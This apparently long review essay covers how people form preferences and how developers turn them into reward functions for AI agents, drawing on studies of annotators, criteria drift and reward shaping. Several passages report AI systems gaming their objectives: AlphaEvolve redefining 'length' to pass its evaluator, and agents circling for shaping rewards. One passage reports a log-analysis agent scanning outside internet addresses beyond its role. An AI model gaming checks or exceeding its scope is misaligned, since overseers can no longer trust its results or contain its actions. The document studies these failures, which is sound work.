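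In another of their studies, 39 students made 12 choices, each among three microwave ovens. They became faster and more confident, and the share of choices that contradicted their final ratings fell from 60% in the first half to 49% in the second. Random choices would contradict the ratings about 67% of the time, leaving aside ties. Because the students gave their ratings at the end, later choices would match them better even if the students' tastes had simply drifted.

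Hoeffler and Ariely distinguish this kind of settling from acquiring a taste. Many people begin with light, sweet beers and come to prefer bitter ones. What they want has changed, rather than their ability to identify what they wanted all along. So even when an experienced user's preferences are stable, a developer may learn little from them about what that user wanted as a beginner.

Preferences that people form while deciding can also fade. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) had 28 students rate job features before seeing any offers. The students then chose between two imaginary jobs. One had a private office and a short commute but lower pay and little vacation, and the other had the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Right after choosing, students rated the good features of their chosen job as more desirable than before and its bad features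 as less undesirable. Their ratings of the rejected job's features shifted the other way. A week later, the desirability ratings no longer differed significantly from the original ones.

In a follow-up with 82 students and two pairs of jobs, the shift had disappeared within 15 minutes in three of the four groups. It remained in the group that had chosen the better-paid job with the cubicle. The importance ratings are also less clear-cut than the paper's summary suggests. On a scale from 0 to 8, the importance students gave to the aspects in which their chosen job was weak fell from 5.7 to about 4.6, and was still only about 4.8 a week later.

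The shifts in these experiments strengthened students' existing leanings rather than reversing them. Simon and colleagues expect changes to last longer when the features are new to people or when people keep returning to the decision. Both are likely with an agent, since many users have never had one and will see the results every day.

There is direct evidence that some effects last beyond the choice that caused them. *Asymmetric dominance* is the tendency to favor one of two options when a third is added that is clearly worse than it but not clearly worse than the other. For example, adding a slower laptop at the same price as a fast one may draw buyers to the fast one and away from a cheap one. In two experiments, *Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences* found that such sets affect how much weight people learn to give each feature, and that the effect persists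 in a later choice. A developer who includes an obviously bad agent in a demonstration may therefore also influence users' later choices.

### Starting from different places

Discovery and construction make different predictions about what happens when similar people start from different places. Suppose a developer randomly gives one group of users a cautious inbox agent and another group a bold one. Each group then revises its agent over many rounds. Let a_n be how many saved minutes the first group thinks are worth one lost message after n rounds, and b_n the same figure for the second. If the users are discovering what they already wanted, and the groups are large enough to be alike on average, then

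|a_n − b_n| → 0

as n grows. If they are constructing their preferences, the difference may persist, and the final objective will depend on the path they took.

Ariely and colleagues ran a version of this test with 132 people, mostly students, who heard the scream and then priced it nine times. Before naming any prices, some had considered listening again for 10 cents and others for 50 cents. The average price was about 40 cents in the low group and 60 cents in the high group, and the difference did not shrink significantly over the nine rounds. This favors the view that preferences are made on the spot, but the session lasted only 25 minutes. The high group also had less chance to learn, because people who asked for more money got to listen less often. They heard an average of 2.8 sounds, compared with 4.5 in the low group.

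Convergence would be stronger evidence if the two groups never saw each other's answers or the same examples, since either could bring their answers closer together, as the auction did. The developer should also measure the preferences again after a week or more, because a difference found on the day of the demonstration may fade. Some differences don't matter. If users don't mind how the agent orders old newsletters, the two groups could settle on different orders and both be satisfied.

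The current evidence for stable preferences is strongest when people rank options on a familiar feature. The students knew they preferred the better wine and the shorter noise, regardless of their social security numbers. Repeated decisions with clear feedback also seem to reveal stable preferences, as with the parent buying a second stroller, although it is hard to rule out that experience created the preference. Simonson would add the likes and dislikes people feel on first contact, but the Tom Sawyer studies cast doubt on that as a general rule.

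Preferences look most constructed when people have to say how much of one thing they would give up for another, especially if the things are new to them. An inbox user surely knows they want to lose fewer messages and save more time, but probably has no settled view on how many minutes saved would make up for one lost message. If a developer suggests ten minutes as an example, the user may give answers near ten and then stay consistent with them. Checking that the user answers more questions of the same kind consistently would not reveal the problem, because the students' prices for the scream were consistent too.

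## Does the way feedback is collected change what a model is trained to do?

A developer who uses RLHF usually gets preferences from *annotators*, people paid to judge a model's outputs, who may never use the finished product. If annotators are like the casino players, whose choices and prices often disagreed, the training objective will depend partly on which question the developer asked.

### From comparisons to a reward

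Developers commonly turn comparisons into a reward with the *Bradley-Terry model*, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each output y has a hidden score r(y), and that the chance of an annotator preferring y₁ to y₂ depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y₁) − r(y₂)))

If two outcomes have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being preferred. A lead of 1.1 raises the higher-scoring outcome's probability to 75%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Training sets the scores to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. If 75 out of 100 annotators prefer one cleared inbox to another, the best-fitting lead is ln(75/25), or about 1.1.

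The formula has no term for how the developer asked the question, so it assumes procedure invariance, which *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) calls "method-independent" preferences. Suppose 75% of annotators prefer the first inbox under one wording and 25% under another. The first wording gives a lead of 1.1, the second gives −1.1, and an equal mix of the two gives zero. The formula fits all three sets of answers well, so the developer could not detect the effect of wording by checking the fit. Repeating questions might reveal it, but in the standard setup that *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) describes, a single randomly chosen annotator answers each query.

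Some versions of the model allow for careless annotators. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) adds a parameter for how committed each annotator is. This parameter helps with inattention, which makes answers more random, but not with a question that biases every attentive annotator in the same direction.

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) gave an early warning that ratings and comparisons can disagree. Some annotators compared 500 pairs of AI answers, while others rated the same answers from 1 to 7. The two methods disagreed on about 59% of pairs, but in most of these cases one method produced a tie and the other picked a winner. They picked opposite winners in 14% of pairs, and some of that was probably disagreement between different people.

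Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's comparisons of answers and another on its ratings, and used each to select the best of 64 answers. They measured how often people preferred the selected answers to those of a reference model. When people compared answers side by side, selection by the comparison-trained model raised this win rate by 11.2 points, and selection by the rating-trained model raised it by 5.3. When people rated answers separately, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points, respectively. A developer would therefore have seen a clear advantage for the comparison-trained model if they evaluated with comparisons, but almost no difference if they evaluated with ratings.

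Developers can also use the two methods for different jobs. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), annotators first score each answer alone on basic requirements such as factual grounding and safety, then compare answers side by side for overall quality.

### Different labels from the same goal

When different ways of collecting feedback give different results, people may want different things or may express the same wants differently. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, separated these possibilities by giving all participants the same goal. Participants learned a game in which a delivery van loses a point for each move, gains a point for each coin and earns 50 for reaching its destination, then compared pairs of short routes. Because everyone had learned the same scoring, differences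 between groups should mostly come from how the researchers collected the preferences.

A person can judge a short clip of behavior in at least two sensible ways. *Partial return* adds up the points earned during the clip. *Regret* measures how far the decisions fell short of the best ones available. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use the example of a lottery, where winning is better than losing but buying a ticket is still a bad decision. Similarly, an inbox agent that deletes an unread message, which luckily turns out to be junk, would do well on partial return but badly on regret.

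The researchers tried to move people toward each rule in three ways. They displayed the relevant number next to each route, trained people to calculate and apply it, or changed only the question. The neutral question, "Which path do you prefer?", became "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret. The table shows the share of preferences that matched the intended rule without and with each change.

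| What changed | Toward partial return | Toward regret |
|---|---|---|
| Display | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

The display had a large effect even though nobody told participants to use the number. Training worked even when people had doubts about the rule. Those who learned to judge by partial return rated their agreement with that rule at 4.2 out of 7, while those who learned to judge by regret rated theirs at 6.3, but both groups followed their rule about 75% of the time.

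Changing the question had a smaller effect, and it moved people only toward partial return. The evidence is also weaker, because each group had only nine people and the statistical tests treated their hundreds of answers as independent. In a follow-up where tunnels moved the van to random places, a question meant to steer people toward a third rule significantly moved them toward regret instead. Developers therefore can't assume that rewording a question will have the intended effect.

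These differences also affected how the van learned to drive. Reward functions learned from preferences collected with the display produced near-optimal driving more often than those learned without it, at nearly every amount of data. But training people to use partial return had disappointing results in the original game, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute to missing kinds of comparison. They see the interface as a tool for getting people to answer in the way the learning algorithm assumes. That is useful if the assumed rule captures what people want, but training annotators to follow a bad rule could hide its flaws.

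People don't always prefer the behavior with the higher displayed score. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of simulated behavior with each clip's score shown above it. In some comparisons, most of them preferred the lower-scoring clip because the other looked clumsy or indirect. The score in that study was only a reference for close calls, whereas the delivery players had learned that points were the whole purpose of the game.

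The collection procedure can also change feedback without distorting it. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the same annotators labeled three similar datasets with different amounts of help. Their labels improved the reward model's test score by 0.4 points when the annotators saw only the conversation and two answers, by 1.1 when they also had guidelines and notes on what each task required, and by 3.2 when they could also use search engines and other AI models. This does not violate procedure invariance, which applies only to equivalent procedures, because the extra help let annotators check facts they would otherwise have had to guess.

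### Annotators who miss a swap

If an annotator's preference is firm, they should object when someone attributes the opposite preference to them. *Choice blindness* is the failure to notice this. In the original experiments, people chose between photos of faces and noticed only 13% of the times the experimenters secretly swapped the chosen photo for the other one.

Wu tested whether people notice when their choice is swapped in the kind of comparison used in RLHF. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI answers and explained some of their choices on a separate page. On four of the 20 trials, that page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants did not report 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four. One participant had chosen an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. The page showed the other answer,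 which called Lucifer itself a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

But a missed swap may show poor memory or careless reading, and Wu's analysis of the explanations partly supports this. In 69 of the 200 cases, people missed the swap but gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so their preference seems to have survived, and they may barely have looked at the new text. In 71 cases, the explanation was too vague to match to either answer. Only 42 explanations, or 21%, clearly drew on the swapped answer, and some of those people may have just described what was in front of them because the page asked for a reason.

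The 91% is also not an estimate of how many labels are wrong, because participants made their choices before the swap and an ordinary annotation project would have kept those choices. Wu would have had to show people the same pairs again later to test whether their choices were stable, which the paper leaves for future work. There is some reason to think they weren't, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56% of comparisons, when guessing would give 50%. Wu also cites earlier experiments in which swaps influenced people's later choices between faces and their voting intentions.

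Wu then measured how unreliable labels affect a reward model by randomly reversing between 10% and 50% of the labels in a set of 160,800 comparisons. Reversing 16.3% of the labels halved the average margin by which a small reward model scored the preferred answer above the other one. For a larger model, halving the margin took 32.6%. *Accuracy*, the share of test pairs where the model scores the preferred answer higher, changed little. The small model's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30%.

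The Bradley-Terry formula helps explain why. If a fraction s of labels is reversed at random, an original probability P becomes

P′ = (1 − s)P + s(1 − P).

When P = 75%, reversing 10% of the labels lowers P to 70%, and reversing 30% lowers it to 60%. The lead shrinks from 1.10 to 0.85 and then to 0.41, but the same answer stays ahead until half the labels are reversed. Accuracy measures only which answer is ahead, so a developer who watches accuracy alone will miss most of the damage.

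Random errors also do less harm than errors concentrated on certain kinds of pairs. Wu reversed 30% of the labels again, this time choosing either the pairs with the clearest winners or the closest calls. The small reward model disagreed with the uncorrupted one on 23% of test pairs when the clearest winners were reversed and on 40% when the closest calls were. Elicitation effects are also likely to be strongest on close calls, so a question that pushes people the same way on every close call could do more harm than the same number of careless mistakes.

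Using AI models as annotators may not solve the problem. Wu tested fifteen, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1. When the models could still see their own reasoning, most corrected a false statement about which answer they had chosen. When only the choice was visible, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false statement 52% of the time, up from 1.5%. When Wu correctly named a model's choice but said that the other answer was much better, the typical model switched in 91% of cases. Newer models may behave differently.

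### Sorting preferences from other answers

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should check whether annotators' answers are preferences at all before working out how to combine them. They place answers on a spectrum according to how much they reveal about what a person values, and suggest a different response to each kind:

| Kind of answer | Typical sign | What to do |
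|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Erratic scores where there is little to have a preference about | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Measurement artifact | Signs of confusion, such as a high score for an answer that only repeats the prompt | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Constructed preference | Scores that change with wording or context | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
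| Genuine preference | Scores that stay similar over time and across wordings | Train on it |

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests. A developer can repeat an item later, reword it, reverse the order of the options, or ask about several items that involve the same value. For example, an annotator's consistency over time is the share of repeated items on which

|first score − second score| ≤ 15

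on a 100-point scale. None of these tests can detect a difference in interpretation. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass them all, as will someone who always takes it to mean "comforting".

Annotators in existing datasets sometimes give the same response very different scores. One scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 repeated items whose scores differed by at least 15 points, and judged 25 to be non-attitudes and 14 to be constructed preferences. These proportions don't apply to annotation in general, because the researchers looked only at inconsistent scores and classified them partly by whether a preference seemed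 plausible.

They also looked at ratings from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful 150 requests to an AI were. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to an equivalent request in different words. Across three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, about 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

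Their most striking claim is that removing the less consistent annotators changes the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of requests. They simulated panels of five annotators and compared panels drawn from everyone with panels drawn only from the more consistent half or only from the less consistent half. In their appendix, they report that the verdict changed for 17 requests with only consistent annotators and for 11 with only inconsistent ones. If the simulation covered all 150 requests, removing inconsistent annotators changed about 11% of verdicts. Adding the two counts gives 28 requests, or about 18.7%, which is close to the figure they claim.

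The measure of consistency is also questionable here. Ghafouri and colleagues based this result on how much a person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, compared with random groups of that person's ratings, not on repeated questions. But Li and colleagues deliberately included requests at eleven levels of harm. A careful annotator should rate a mild privacy request far below a serious one, which would count as inconsistency under this measure. Someone who gave every privacy request a 90 would look perfectly consistent. This may partly explain why the "consistent" half rated harm 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering annotators this way improves a reward model.

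Repeating questions is a better test and fairly cheap. Repeating 5% of them would add an estimated $250 to a $5,000 project. Each repeat would come after at least 20 other questions, so that annotators don't just remember their answer. Even then, a different answer might mean that the annotator's standards changed during grading.

### From annotators to users

Most of these annotators judged text for strangers and had nothing to lose if a model learned the wrong thing. Someone deciding how an agent should treat their own mail has more reason to think carefully and knows which senders matter. People seem to notice more swaps when they care about the subject. In an earlier study that Wu cites, they noticed between a third and a half of the swaps when the answers were about their own moral and political views, far more than 9%, though they still missed at least half.

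Users of agents may be more vulnerable in another respect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that the difference between partial return and regret largely disappears when a model makes a single decision, such as writing one answer. The difference matters when people judge a sequence of actions, which is what an agent produces. A user who watches an agent handle email for ten minutes could reasonably judge the state of the inbox at the end or the risks the agent took along the way, and the wording of the question may affect which one they judge.

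Unstable answers can still be worth learning from. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who prefers A to B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible. The Bradley-Terry model would represent it as a modest reward difference of about 1.1. But this works only if the developer collects answers in a range of contexts. If the context largely determines the answer and every annotator sees the same screen, nearly all of them may choose A, or nearly all B, and the reward model will treat a weak preference as a strong one.

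Adding more annotators doesn't fix that. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test of how people react to advertising in AI answers, compared random halves of its data and found that the overall preferences matched almost perfectly, with reliabilities of 0.97 and 0.98. This is good evidence that the averages didn't depend much on which answers happened to be in the data. But both halves came from the same interface, so they would share any bias it caused. A developer with only one user can't average over many people, and can learn how firm a preference is only by asking that person about the same behavior more than once and in more than one way.

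## What do people learn about their requirements by looking at outputs?

People who grade a model's outputs may change their standards as they go. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) named this *criteria drift* in *Who Validates the Validators?* They noticed it while testing EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a language model's output. One language model suggests criteria, such as a word limit, and the developer edits the list. Another model writes several candidate checks for each criterion while the developer marks sample outputs as good or bad. EvalGen keeps the checks that agree best with those marks.

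### Nine developers and a hundred tweets

Nine people who had built products with language models each tried EvalGen for up to 40 minutes. Shankar and colleagues gave them a ready-made task, in which a model had to pick out up to three well-known entities from each of 100 tweets and describe each entity in a sentence, without extracting hashtags as entities.

Five of the nine developers wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two developers wanted every entity to be a proper noun, and at first they marked down any output with an exception. After seeing more outputs, they decided it was enough for most entities to be proper nouns. Another developer began to wonder whether the rule against hashtags still allowed the model to turn "#Nike" into "Nike", and said "it's hard to know until you see it".

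The hashtag rule also led to a mistranslated requirement. EvalGen's check looked only for the # character. This suited a developer who objected to the symbol, but not one who wanted Nike left out altogether. The second developer worked out what the rule should mean only after grading several outputs, so the preference was probably unnoticed or unformed until then. The study can't establish whether the new criteria were unsaid requirements or unnoticed preferences. The change from "all" to "most" looks more like an unformed preference, or like settling for what the model could do.

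Shankar and colleagues conclude that people can't fully determine their criteria before judging outputs, because some criteria depend on the particular outputs they see. They doubt that more time would have helped participants settle their criteria, since participants were adapting them to the model's behavior. But a study of nine people can show only that criteria sometimes change, not that it's impossible to determine them fully beforehand. No participant graded outputs from a second model, which would have shown whether the same person ended up with different criteria. Most participants also kept the task they were given, so they had less reason to arrive with firm views than a user has about their own inbox.

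The grades could mislead a developer. One participant twice marked an output as bad just to be consistent with earlier grades. A reward model trained on those grades would learn a standard that the participant had given up.

### Criteria written before and after

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Criteria Development Across Domain Experts, Lay Users, and Models*, asked people to write criteria in two stages. Participants first read only a request to an AI, such as a question about breakfast cereal or a student's half-solved equation, and wrote down what a good answer should do. They then saw three answers and could add to or refine their criteria.

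The full results appear in Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*. Five dietitians, five math teachers and ten lay users each worked through three requests, and five language models did the same for both subjects. These are the average numbers of criteria per person or model, added up from the paper's breakdown by theme:

| Who wrote the criteria | Before seeing answers | Added or refined afterward |
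|---|---|---|
| Dietitians | 22.4 | 25.6 |
| Math teachers | 14.4 | 17.4 |
| Lay users, nutrition | 19.2 | 14.0 |
| Lay users, math | 13.4 | 14.4 |
| Models, nutrition | 27.2 | 23.4 |
| Models, math | 25.8 | 17.6 |

More than half of the experts' entries came after they saw the answers, and the topics of their criteria changed too. Dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand before they saw the answers, but wrote an average of 4.2 afterward. Neither group of experts mentioned visual formatting until they had seen it in the answers, whereas lay users asked for it from the start.

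People probably learned less from the answers than these numbers suggest. Participants spent about 10 minutes on the first stage of each request and 15 on the second, and the researchers asked them to refine or add criteria. No comparison group spent the extra 15 minutes thinking without seeing answers, so participants might have added some of the criteria anyway.

Many of the additions look like requirements people already had but had not stated. When an answer about weight loss recommended a paleo diet and carb cycling, a dietitian added a rule against both. The dietitian almost certainly disapproved of those diets already and had not thought to list them. Other additions are harder to classify. After one answer began by saying whether a cereal was a good choice, a dietitian required answers to do that "right away". The dietitian may have had this preference without noticing it, or the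 answer may have created it.

Szymanski and colleagues ask whether such cases are real drift or something like *overfitting*, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training data. Experts, lay users and models all added criteria that described features of the answers they were given. Only the experts and lay users also added criteria for things that were wrong or missing. In one case, a model's criterion called for an answer to explain how refined grains relate to the glycemic index, while a dietitian wanted it to avoid the term.

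Shankar and colleagues point out that instructors often update their grading rubrics as they see more students' mistakes. Szymanski and colleagues instead cite the advice to write the rubric before reading any student's work, and recommend that experts write their criteria before seeing outputs. A developer can write criteria first and still revise them later, keeping the original list and recording which output prompted each change.

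Criteria don't always change much after people see outputs. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) describes a project in which experts helped write criteria for an educational chatbot and then used the chatbot. The experts reported some usability problems, but the team made no major structural changes to the criteria.

### When a grade changes but the standard does not

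Some apparent drift may be noise. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers at Duke University rate the same human-written research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average rating rose by 0.44 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.12). Individual ratings were much less steady. Zhang and colleagues calculated that one person's rating would have to move by about 4.4 points for anyone to be confident that their opinion had changed.

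Yet the weight the researchers gave to qualities such as originality and clarity when judging an idea overall, as estimated by Zhang and colleagues, did not shift noticeably. A changed grade therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a person wants something different. The EvalGen participants who moved from "all" to "most" are better evidence of drift, because they could say which rule they had changed.

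Zhang and colleagues also used the first ratings to tune a system for selecting AI-generated ideas. The apparent improvement disappeared once they corrected for the change in how people rated the repeated idea. But the correction relies on one noisy rating per person at each stage, so this result is only weak evidence that the tuning didn't help.

### How a requirement for an agent becomes a test

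The studies so far involved single answers, which people can read in a minute. The broadest evidence on agents comes from *Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents* (2026), for which Cannavale, Della Porta and colleagues interviewed 36 practitioners in Europe, Canada and the United States. From the interviews they built a theory called Behavioral Agent Requirement Discovery (BARD), which describes a cycle of four stages. A tension at each stage pushes the team into the next.

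| Stage | What the team does | Tension |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Clarifies a vague need and decides which parts call for an agent | Requirement or implementation: developers write the agent's standing instructions like code, but those instructions also settle what it must do |
| Build | Writes the instructions and chooses a model and tools | Control or unpredictability: tight constraints make the agent safer but remove the flexibility that made it useful |
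| Evaluate | Judges behavior on test cases, awkward cases and repeated runs | Client or technical team: the people who build the agent usually don't decide whether it is good enough |
| Discover | Revises the requirements in response to failures | Fixed specification or failures: no document written in advance covers everything the running agent does |

Two conditions shape the whole cycle. One is who takes part and who has authority, which may include regulators as well as the client. The other is that the agent is *non-deterministic*, meaning it may behave differently each time it gets the same task. Cannavale and colleagues consider this the reason the cycle exists, since checking a requirement once isn't enough.

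Requirements also turn into evaluation criteria because agents are non-deterministic. Suppose the inbox user says, "Keep every message that still needs an answer." In ordinary software, a developer could test the rule and fix any violation, but with an agent, the developer might collect 40 messages that need answers and run the agent on them five times, giving it 200 chances to make a mistake. The developer then has to decide how many mistakes are acceptable, say two. The requirement has then become the criterion "archives no more than 1% of messages that need an answer, across repeated runs".

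The user never mentioned 1% and may have no view about it, since error rates are hard to judge without a comparison. The user's sentence may have fully stated what they knew they wanted, while the test requires a preference they have not formed.

Most of the failures that practitioners described point to requirements that people already had but left unsaid. After reviewing its agent's mistakes, one team added a requirement that it should not sound confident without grounds, and the product manager delayed the release. Another interviewee's log-analysis agent took its "analyst" persona too literally and began writing scripts to scan outside internet addresses. Anyone on those teams would probably have said no if asked beforehand whether the agent should do these things. Cannavale and colleagues, however, treat such requirements as latent ones that the agent's behavior brings to light.

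The interviews are limited evidence about users. Most of the interviewees were developers, so they were often describing someone else's wishes. The researchers also did not inspect the prompts or tests. In 24 of the 36 interviews, people talked about discovering requirements through iteration. Interviewees were not all asked the same questions, so this doesn't show that two-thirds of projects needed iteration. One interviewee on a small, well-defined project said the first requirements were "pretty spot on".

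### Mathematicians who had to fix the score

Mathematicians are probably better than most people at saying exactly what they want. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) studied 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program to raise its score. The user supplies a problem statement, a starting program and an evaluation function, which calculates the score and so serves as the objective. Over three months, the mathematicians ran more than 2,300 experiments on problems they chose themselves.

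Bäuerle and colleagues use *intentmaking* for the process of discovering, framing and refining a problem specification by interacting with an AI system. In one case, a participant wanted to slice every edge of a geometric figure with as few flat cuts, or hyperplanes, as possible. The score gave AlphaEvolve too little guidance, because a solution with six cuts got the same score whether or not it was close to working with five. The participant and the AlphaEvolve team discussed giving partial credit, with a high penalty for missed edges. A simple version would minimize

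cost = h + 10m

where h is the number of cuts and m is the number of missed edges. A complete solution with six cuts costs 6. With five cuts, missing eight edges costs 85, missing one costs 15 and missing none costs 5. AlphaEvolve can now tell that it is getting closer to a five-cut solution, but an incomplete one still loses to six cuts that slice everything.

This case doesn't fit any of the four shortfalls. The participant knew what counted as success throughout, and the original score ranked complete solutions correctly but didn't help the search find better ones. A developer training an agent may likewise have to change the reward function even when the user's description was complete and the translation was accurate.

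In other cases, participants had mistranslated their requirements. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve wrote a program that exploited the evaluation function by creating a new type of list and changing what "length" meant for it, without solving the problem. An AI reviewer in AlphaEvolve's interface looked for known loopholes before each experiment, but new ones still appeared during the runs. Participants learned to start an exploratory run, watch it and restart with a better specification. One ran a series of short experiments on a matrix problem before committing to runs that lasted several days.

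Bäuerle and colleagues argue that users typically don't fully know how to *describe* their objective before they start. Their cases support this, but are weaker evidence that the mathematicians didn't know what they wanted. Most participants deliberately kept their first description brief because they expected to refine it. One chose not to think about it for long because correcting the system's guess seemed easier. The participants faced no strict limits on computing costs, and the interface let them test a setup cheaply before a full run. People may well write more careful descriptions when they have to pay for another round of training with each revision.

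### How often would the first description have been enough?

These studies show that people revise their requirements, but they can't show how common this is because they rely on interviews and small samples. The total of 2,300 experiments isn't a measure of it either, since it covers many different problems.

In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026), 24 people used a spreadsheet agent with a planning mode that asked clarifying questions before editing anything. Participants gave 44% of their requirements in answer to those questions and only 14% after the agent had edited the spreadsheet. Without the planning mode, they stated about as many requirements but took more turns to refine the result. This suggests that people could have stated many of their later requirements before seeing any output. But a question can prompt someone to form a preference, just as an output can.

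Many later requests are also predictable. *Edit Recommendation* (2026) tested whether the language model GPT-6.1 Sol could predict the changes users would request to something an AI had made. With five attempts, it matched 66% of the requests with one requirement, but only 13% of those with three or more. A predictable request may well be a requirement the user had but didn't state, although most people might also react the same way to an obvious flaw they had never thought about.

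Counting follow-up messages is less informative. *MonitrLLM* (2026) found at least one follow-up in 61.5% of conversations with language models, and those conversations failed 2.5 times as often as single exchanges, so many of the follow-ups were probably attempts to fix a bad answer to a clear request. The absence of a follow-up doesn't prove that the first request was enough either, because some users gave up.

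Even a better count would not show whether people had discovered a preference or formed one. *The Boundaries of Automation* (2026) suggests checking whether similar users who see different proposals end up with different goals, much like the comparison of cautious and bold inbox agents.

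## What happens when experts revise a reward function after watching the agent?

People who train agents with reinforcement learning usually propose a reward function, train an agent on it, watch what the agent does and then revise the function. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) mentions a joking name for this iterative specification, "graduate student descent". *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 experts and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error.

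A designer may revise a reward to describe the task more accurately or just to help the agent learn faster. The most accurate reward is often one point for success and nothing otherwise, but an untrained agent may never succeed by chance. Designers therefore add *shaping* rewards for steps along the way, such as a bonus for picking up the key to a locked door. A bonus that speeds up learning can also change which behavior scores best.

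### Four numbers for a hungry agent

Booth and colleagues asked 30 people to write a reward function for a small game called Hungry Thirsty. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another, and its goal is to avoid being hungry for as many of 200 steps as possible. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can't eat while thirsty. On each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty and having to return to the water. Participants had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Most were PhD students, but anyone who had passed a class that covered reinforcement learning in depth counted as an expert.

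A simple, correct reward gives one point for every step without hunger and zero otherwise. All the available algorithms could learn from it, yet 97% of participants added shaping. Booth and colleagues then calculated the best policy for each submitted reward and checked whether it did as well as the best policy for the correct reward. With food and water in adjacent corners, 83% did as well, but with food and water in opposite corners, only 47% did.

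One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. This ranking is plausible, since an agent that isn't thirsty can at least eat when it finds food. But the best policy for this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever.

The reason is easiest to see on a 4×4 grid with food and water in opposite corners, nine steps apart. Suppose the agent walks to the food and is lucky enough not to get thirsty on the way, which has a probability of 0.9⁹, or about 39%. It then eats ten times on average before it has to walk back. Leaving out discounting, the trip earns:

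| Part of the trip | Steps | Reward per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking to the food, hungry | 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Eating, neither hungry nor thirsty | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Eating, but now thirsty | 1 | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| Walking back, hungry and thirsty | 9 | −1 | −9 |
| Whole trip | 28 | | 2.35 |

If drinking keeps thirst away, an agent that stays at the water for the same 28 steps earns 28 × 0.3 = 8.4 points. Unlucky trips are even worse, because the agent must turn back without eating. Under the correct reward function, the lucky trip would earn 10 points and drinking would earn none.

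A designer who watched this agent might blame the 0.3 and change it to zero. Staying at the water would then earn nothing, but the lucky trip would earn −0.35, so the agent would still stay. The penalty for walking back hungry and thirsty is also too large compared with the reward for eating. The designer can tell from the agent's behavior that something is wrong with the four numbers, but not which of them to change.

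Booth and colleagues blame such failures mainly on people judging each state separately, as 83% of participants did. The learning algorithm adds up rewards over time, so a small reward collected on every step may outweigh a large one that takes many steps to reach. Only 30% of participants mentioned anything like this.

Another participant remarked that an agent might collect positive rewards at the water instead of looking for food, but still chose a reward function that could cause this. It gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 for being only one of the two, and −0.05 for being both. By the same arithmetic, a lucky trip earns more than staying at the water when the food is three steps away (10.85 against 8), but less when it is nine steps away (13.55 against 14). The game picked a new layout at random each time a participant trained an agent, so someone who got easy layouts could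 watch the agent succeed and see no reason to revise.

The same mistake occurs outside this game. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that was supposed to finish a boat race but got a shaping reward for hitting green blocks along the track. It went in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly. Language models that write reward functions also make this mistake. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that gave an agent 0.02 points for every step forward in a puzzle about finding a key and unlocking a door. The agent walked in circles and solved the puzzle only about 5% of the time.

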